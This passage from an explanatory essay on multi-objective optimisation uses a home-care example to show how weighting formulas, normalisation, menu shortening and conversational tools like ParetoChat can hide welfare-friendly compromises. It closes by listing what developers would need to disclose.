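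Frommann also varied the fuzzy rules, and his tests show how much a developer can decide without the user seeing it. When he changed the rule's conclusion from "desirable" to "tolerable", every reference on the dented front led to the same end, with the first score at its best and the second at its worst. If the second score were client welfare, a manager could name 99 different compromises and get the worst one for the clients every time. Frommann also kept the original rule and added another, under which one undesirable score makes the whole outcome undesirable. The program then returned nearly the same balanced outcome for every reference.

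The four formulas are not strictly comparable, because the fuzzy formula is set by a reference point on a known front, while the other three are set by weights. On a real problem, nobody could place that point on the front before finding the front.

### Why even steps give uneven outcomes

Developers who want to offer users a range of outcomes commonly run the optimiser with evenly spaced weights. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain why the outcomes then bunch together. (They are not the team behind the simulated city.) As the weight w rises steadily from 0 to 1, the selected outcome f(w) moves along the front at a changing speed,

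v(w) = |f′(w)|.

Integrating the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled, s(w), and Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) is the share of the front covered so far. The weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 give N + 1 evenly spaced outcomes.

The rounded square's front is a quarter circle of radius 80, and the speed along it is 80/((1 − w)² + w²), which is 80 at the ends and 160 in the middle. Raising the welfare weight from 0 to 0.25 covers about 20% of the arc, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 covers about 30%. Weights of 0.29, 0.5 and 0.71 divide the arc into four roughly equal parts.

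Usually nobody knows the speed in advance, so SURF estimates it. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each one, and measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes. It then moves the weights towards the values that would make those distances equal, and repeats.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure that penalises the submarine for straying from a reference policy. The penalty makes the whole front reachable by weighted sums. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 17 times the shortest, and the hypervolume was less than half of SURF's after the same amount of training. SURF reduced the gap ratio to 1.45. On a task that trades fishing against collecting wood, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of only 1.75, so there was little to correct.

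They also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. SURF roughly halved the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest and raised hypervolume by 7%. Each estimate used only 64 prompts, so the gaps are uncertain.

Better spacing cannot add outcomes that the formula cannot select. For two non-convex fronts, Jiang and colleagues therefore paired SURF with Chebyshev scalarisation instead, and report that SURF improved the spacing there too.

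An evenly spaced menu is not neutral either, because distance depends on units. If the company recorded welfare in smaller units, welfare differences would make up more of the distance between plans, and the program would select different plans to show.

### What a weight means after rescaling

Changing units also changes what a given weight selects. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, each outcome on the front has a position between 0 and 1. Equal weights select position 0.5 in the original version. If the optimiser's first objective is multiplied by three, they select 0.75, although the front is the same.

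Developers often normalise the scores to prevent such accidents, so that 0 is the worst value on the front and 1 is the best. Setting a weight then means comparing the full range of one score with the full range of the other. On the home-care front, with a welfare weight of 0.5, 80 points of welfare count as much as 60 points of efficiency, so one point of welfare counts three-quarters as much as one point of efficiency. A manager who enters 0.5 because she thinks welfare and efficiency matter equally may not have meant to count a point of welfare for less.

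The ranges also depend on which plans are available. With a normalised welfare weight of 0.55, B scores 0.58 and D scores 0.55, so the company runs B. If it then deletes A, which it was not using, efficiency and welfare both range from 40 to 90 on the remaining front. B now scores 0.45 and D still scores 0.55, so the company switches to D, and the clients gain 50 points of welfare. A company that normalises should therefore fix the ranges and publish them.

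### Stating preferences before the optimiser runs

Some software needs its settings chosen in advance. Ceyhan describes the dispatch system at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, which assigns orders to couriers on a regular schedule. Nobody could review alternatives at every run, so the company configures weights or priorities for each market beforehand.

Fixed settings need only one optimisation per decision. They also have a fairness advantage, because a company that publishes its rule before it knows who will gain cannot adjust the rule afterwards to favour somebody. But the manager has to choose an exchange rate between the objectives before she knows what outcome it will produce.

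The developer of an AI system can also either build preferences into the training or apply them to the trained system's output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for applying them after training when the preferences may change.

Suppose a care company uses a program to predict whether a client will fall this week. If the company considers a missed fall four times as bad as a needless visit, it should send a carer whenever the probability is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it later decides that a missed fall is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10% and the program needs no retraining. A developer could instead penalise missed falls more heavily during training. Gans worries that the program may then learn less, because some distinctions between clients no longer bring enough benefit to be worth learning, and changing the threshold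 later cannot recover them.

Gans proves that learning accurate probabilities first is at least as good for every later decision, provided that building in preferences reduces the reward for better information and that one of the two trained programs is at least as informative as the other. The first condition can fail, because he shows that under the standard way of weighting errors it holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. The theorem also assumes that people use the probabilities well, but he cites a study of radiologists who overrode accurate AI predictions with worse judgements of their own. When attention is scarce, a less informative program with the preferences built in can lead to better decisions.

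Gans notes that a developer can often avoid this dilemma by keeping the accurate predictor and showing users a few risk bands or a recommendation. Whoever sets the bands then decides which clients get a visit.

He applies a similar argument to language models. He assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/κ), where a smaller κ means stronger training. Suppose a model proposes the five home-care plans with equal probability, and the developer trains it on the raw scores with a welfare weight of 0.4. At κ = 5, it proposes B 65% of the time and D 9%. At κ = 1, it proposes D about once in 22,000 proposals. A manager who later prefers a welfare weight of 0.6 would do better with the untrained model and a program that ranks its proposals.

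That alternative depends on how good the search is. Gans compares the trained model with an ideal system that always finds the best answer for the new weights, whereas a real system has to generate many candidates, each of which takes computation. He finds that building the objective into training does help if the objective is stable and the scores are accurate. Waiting also doesn't make C reachable, because his later choice still uses a weighted sum.

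### Computing the front first

The opposite arrangement is to compute the front first and let people choose from it. Its great advantage is that they can see what they are giving up. A manager can look at plans A, B, C and D and decide that a welfare of 55 is good enough, without expressing that view as a number. A clients' representative can look at the same plans and disagree with her.

This works for four plans. In Ceyhan's test problems, which involve choosing items under a budget, the front averaged 162 outcomes with two objectives and 4,928 with three. Nobody can compare thousands of plans, so a program has to shorten the list.

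The work of producing the list also grows quickly with the number of objectives. Weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1 give 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Solving them all may be practical if each takes a second. But when each combination requires training a language model, developers try only a few, as Jiang and colleagues did with six weights for two rewards.

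Whoever shortens the list can decide the result without choosing a plan. If the home-care software generates its menu with weighted sums, the manager sees A, B and D but not C. She may pick B, believing that she has considered every reasonable option. Even if a better generator finds C, it can still be dropped when the list is shortened. A program that selects the two plans with the largest combined hypervolume would show B and D, which cover 93% of the area under the full front. It would leave out C, the only plan that keeps both scores at 55 or above.

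### Revising the request after each result

With repeated revision, the user doesn't have to choose weights before seeing any results or search through a long list of plans. She sees one plan or a few and says what she dislikes, and the optimiser produces new ones, as in Wierzbicki's procedure with target levels. She learns what is possible as she goes, and the software computes only the part of the Pareto front that interests her.

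Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets the user adjust the compromise in ordinary language. The user might say that a plan is too expensive and ask for something in between. A language model translates the request into a formula with its parameters, a solver runs it, and the program explains the result and waits for the next request.

Ceyhan compared it with two established methods, using another language model as an artificial user. This user could look up how much it valued each outcome but did not know the formula behind the values. In one established method, the user gives target levels, and in the other, NIMBUS, the user says which objectives should improve and which may get worse. Each method had 120 sessions in which the user's values were a weighted sum of the objectives and 120 in which they showed diminishing returns.

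| | ParetoChat | Target levels | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes reviewed, average by type of problem | 5.3–6.6 | 8.7–25.0 | 10.5–20.9 |
| Sessions that found the best outcome, weighted-sum values | 41 | 47 | 42 |
| Sessions that found the best outcome, diminishing returns | 29 | 56 | 38 |

ParetoChat required much less from the user and did about as well when her values were a weighted sum. It did worse when her values showed diminishing returns, which is how the home-care manager values welfare. On every type of problem, the average loss was below 7% of the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes on the front. When Ceyhan told the artificial user to continue for at least 15 rounds, the sessions that found the best outcome on problems with three objectives and weighted-sum values rose from 1 in 30 to 9 in 30.

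People are less patient than the artificial user, and their values are less stable. Ceyhan cites work from the 1990s in which Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius observed that people often stop after a few rounds and that the plan they accept may depend on where they started. The developer usually chooses that starting point by choosing the first screen. A manager whose first screen shows A may be content with B, while one who starts from D may find B unacceptable.

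Translating a user's request into weights adds another risk. Ceyhan used ParetoChat on past dispatch problems, including one with 449 orders and 284 couriers. The user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat put 80% of the weight on delay and found a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked for less delay, it used the same weights again. At the third request it raised the weight to 90%, which saved three minutes of delay but added 35 minutes of travel to pickups. It put delay strictly first only after the user named the technical method for doing so, which a client's family would not know. The resulting plan was worse than the previous one because pickups were later and nothing else improved.

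The formulas available in the conversation matter even more. Ceyhan restricted ParetoChat to weighted sums and strict priorities because the dispatch software supports only those two. If the home-care company configured ParetoChat the same way, that setting would rule out C before a manager typed anything. However often she asked for a plan between B and D, ParetoChat would adjust the weights and return B or D again, and she would probably conclude that no such plan existed. With a formula that accepts target levels, or with limits on the scores, the same request could produce C.

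The conversation also has only one user. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat has no mechanism for group decisions and does not look for concerns missing from the list of objectives. In the courier problem, all three objectives are totals of delay or travel time, so a plan that makes the same few customers wait every evening can score as well as one that spreads the delays among customers.

### What a developer would have to disclose

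Ceyhan considers visible parameters, a log of the session and a chance to correct mistakes essential to such an interface. They would let an outsider check how the software interpreted each request. They would not expose an outcome that the software never generated, so a complete log of the home-care company's weighted sums could list A, B and D and contain no trace of C. To see which welfare compromises the software excluded, outsiders would need the following:

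- the plans that the developer ruled out before optimisation, and the constraints that ruled them out
- how the developer measures each score, whose welfare it pools, and the ranges used to normalise it
- the full formula, including small constants, fixed rules and any setting that users cannot change
- the outcomes selected across the whole range of settings, with the share of settings that leads to each
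- the results of a second method that can reach unsupported outcomes, such as a welfare floor raised in steps, and how close the solver came to a proven optimum (for a trained model, this means training more models, so the developer can report only the compromises it tried)
- who chose the current settings, which alternatives that person saw, and whether the people whose welfare is at stake had any say

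For the home-care company, the fifth item would reveal C.
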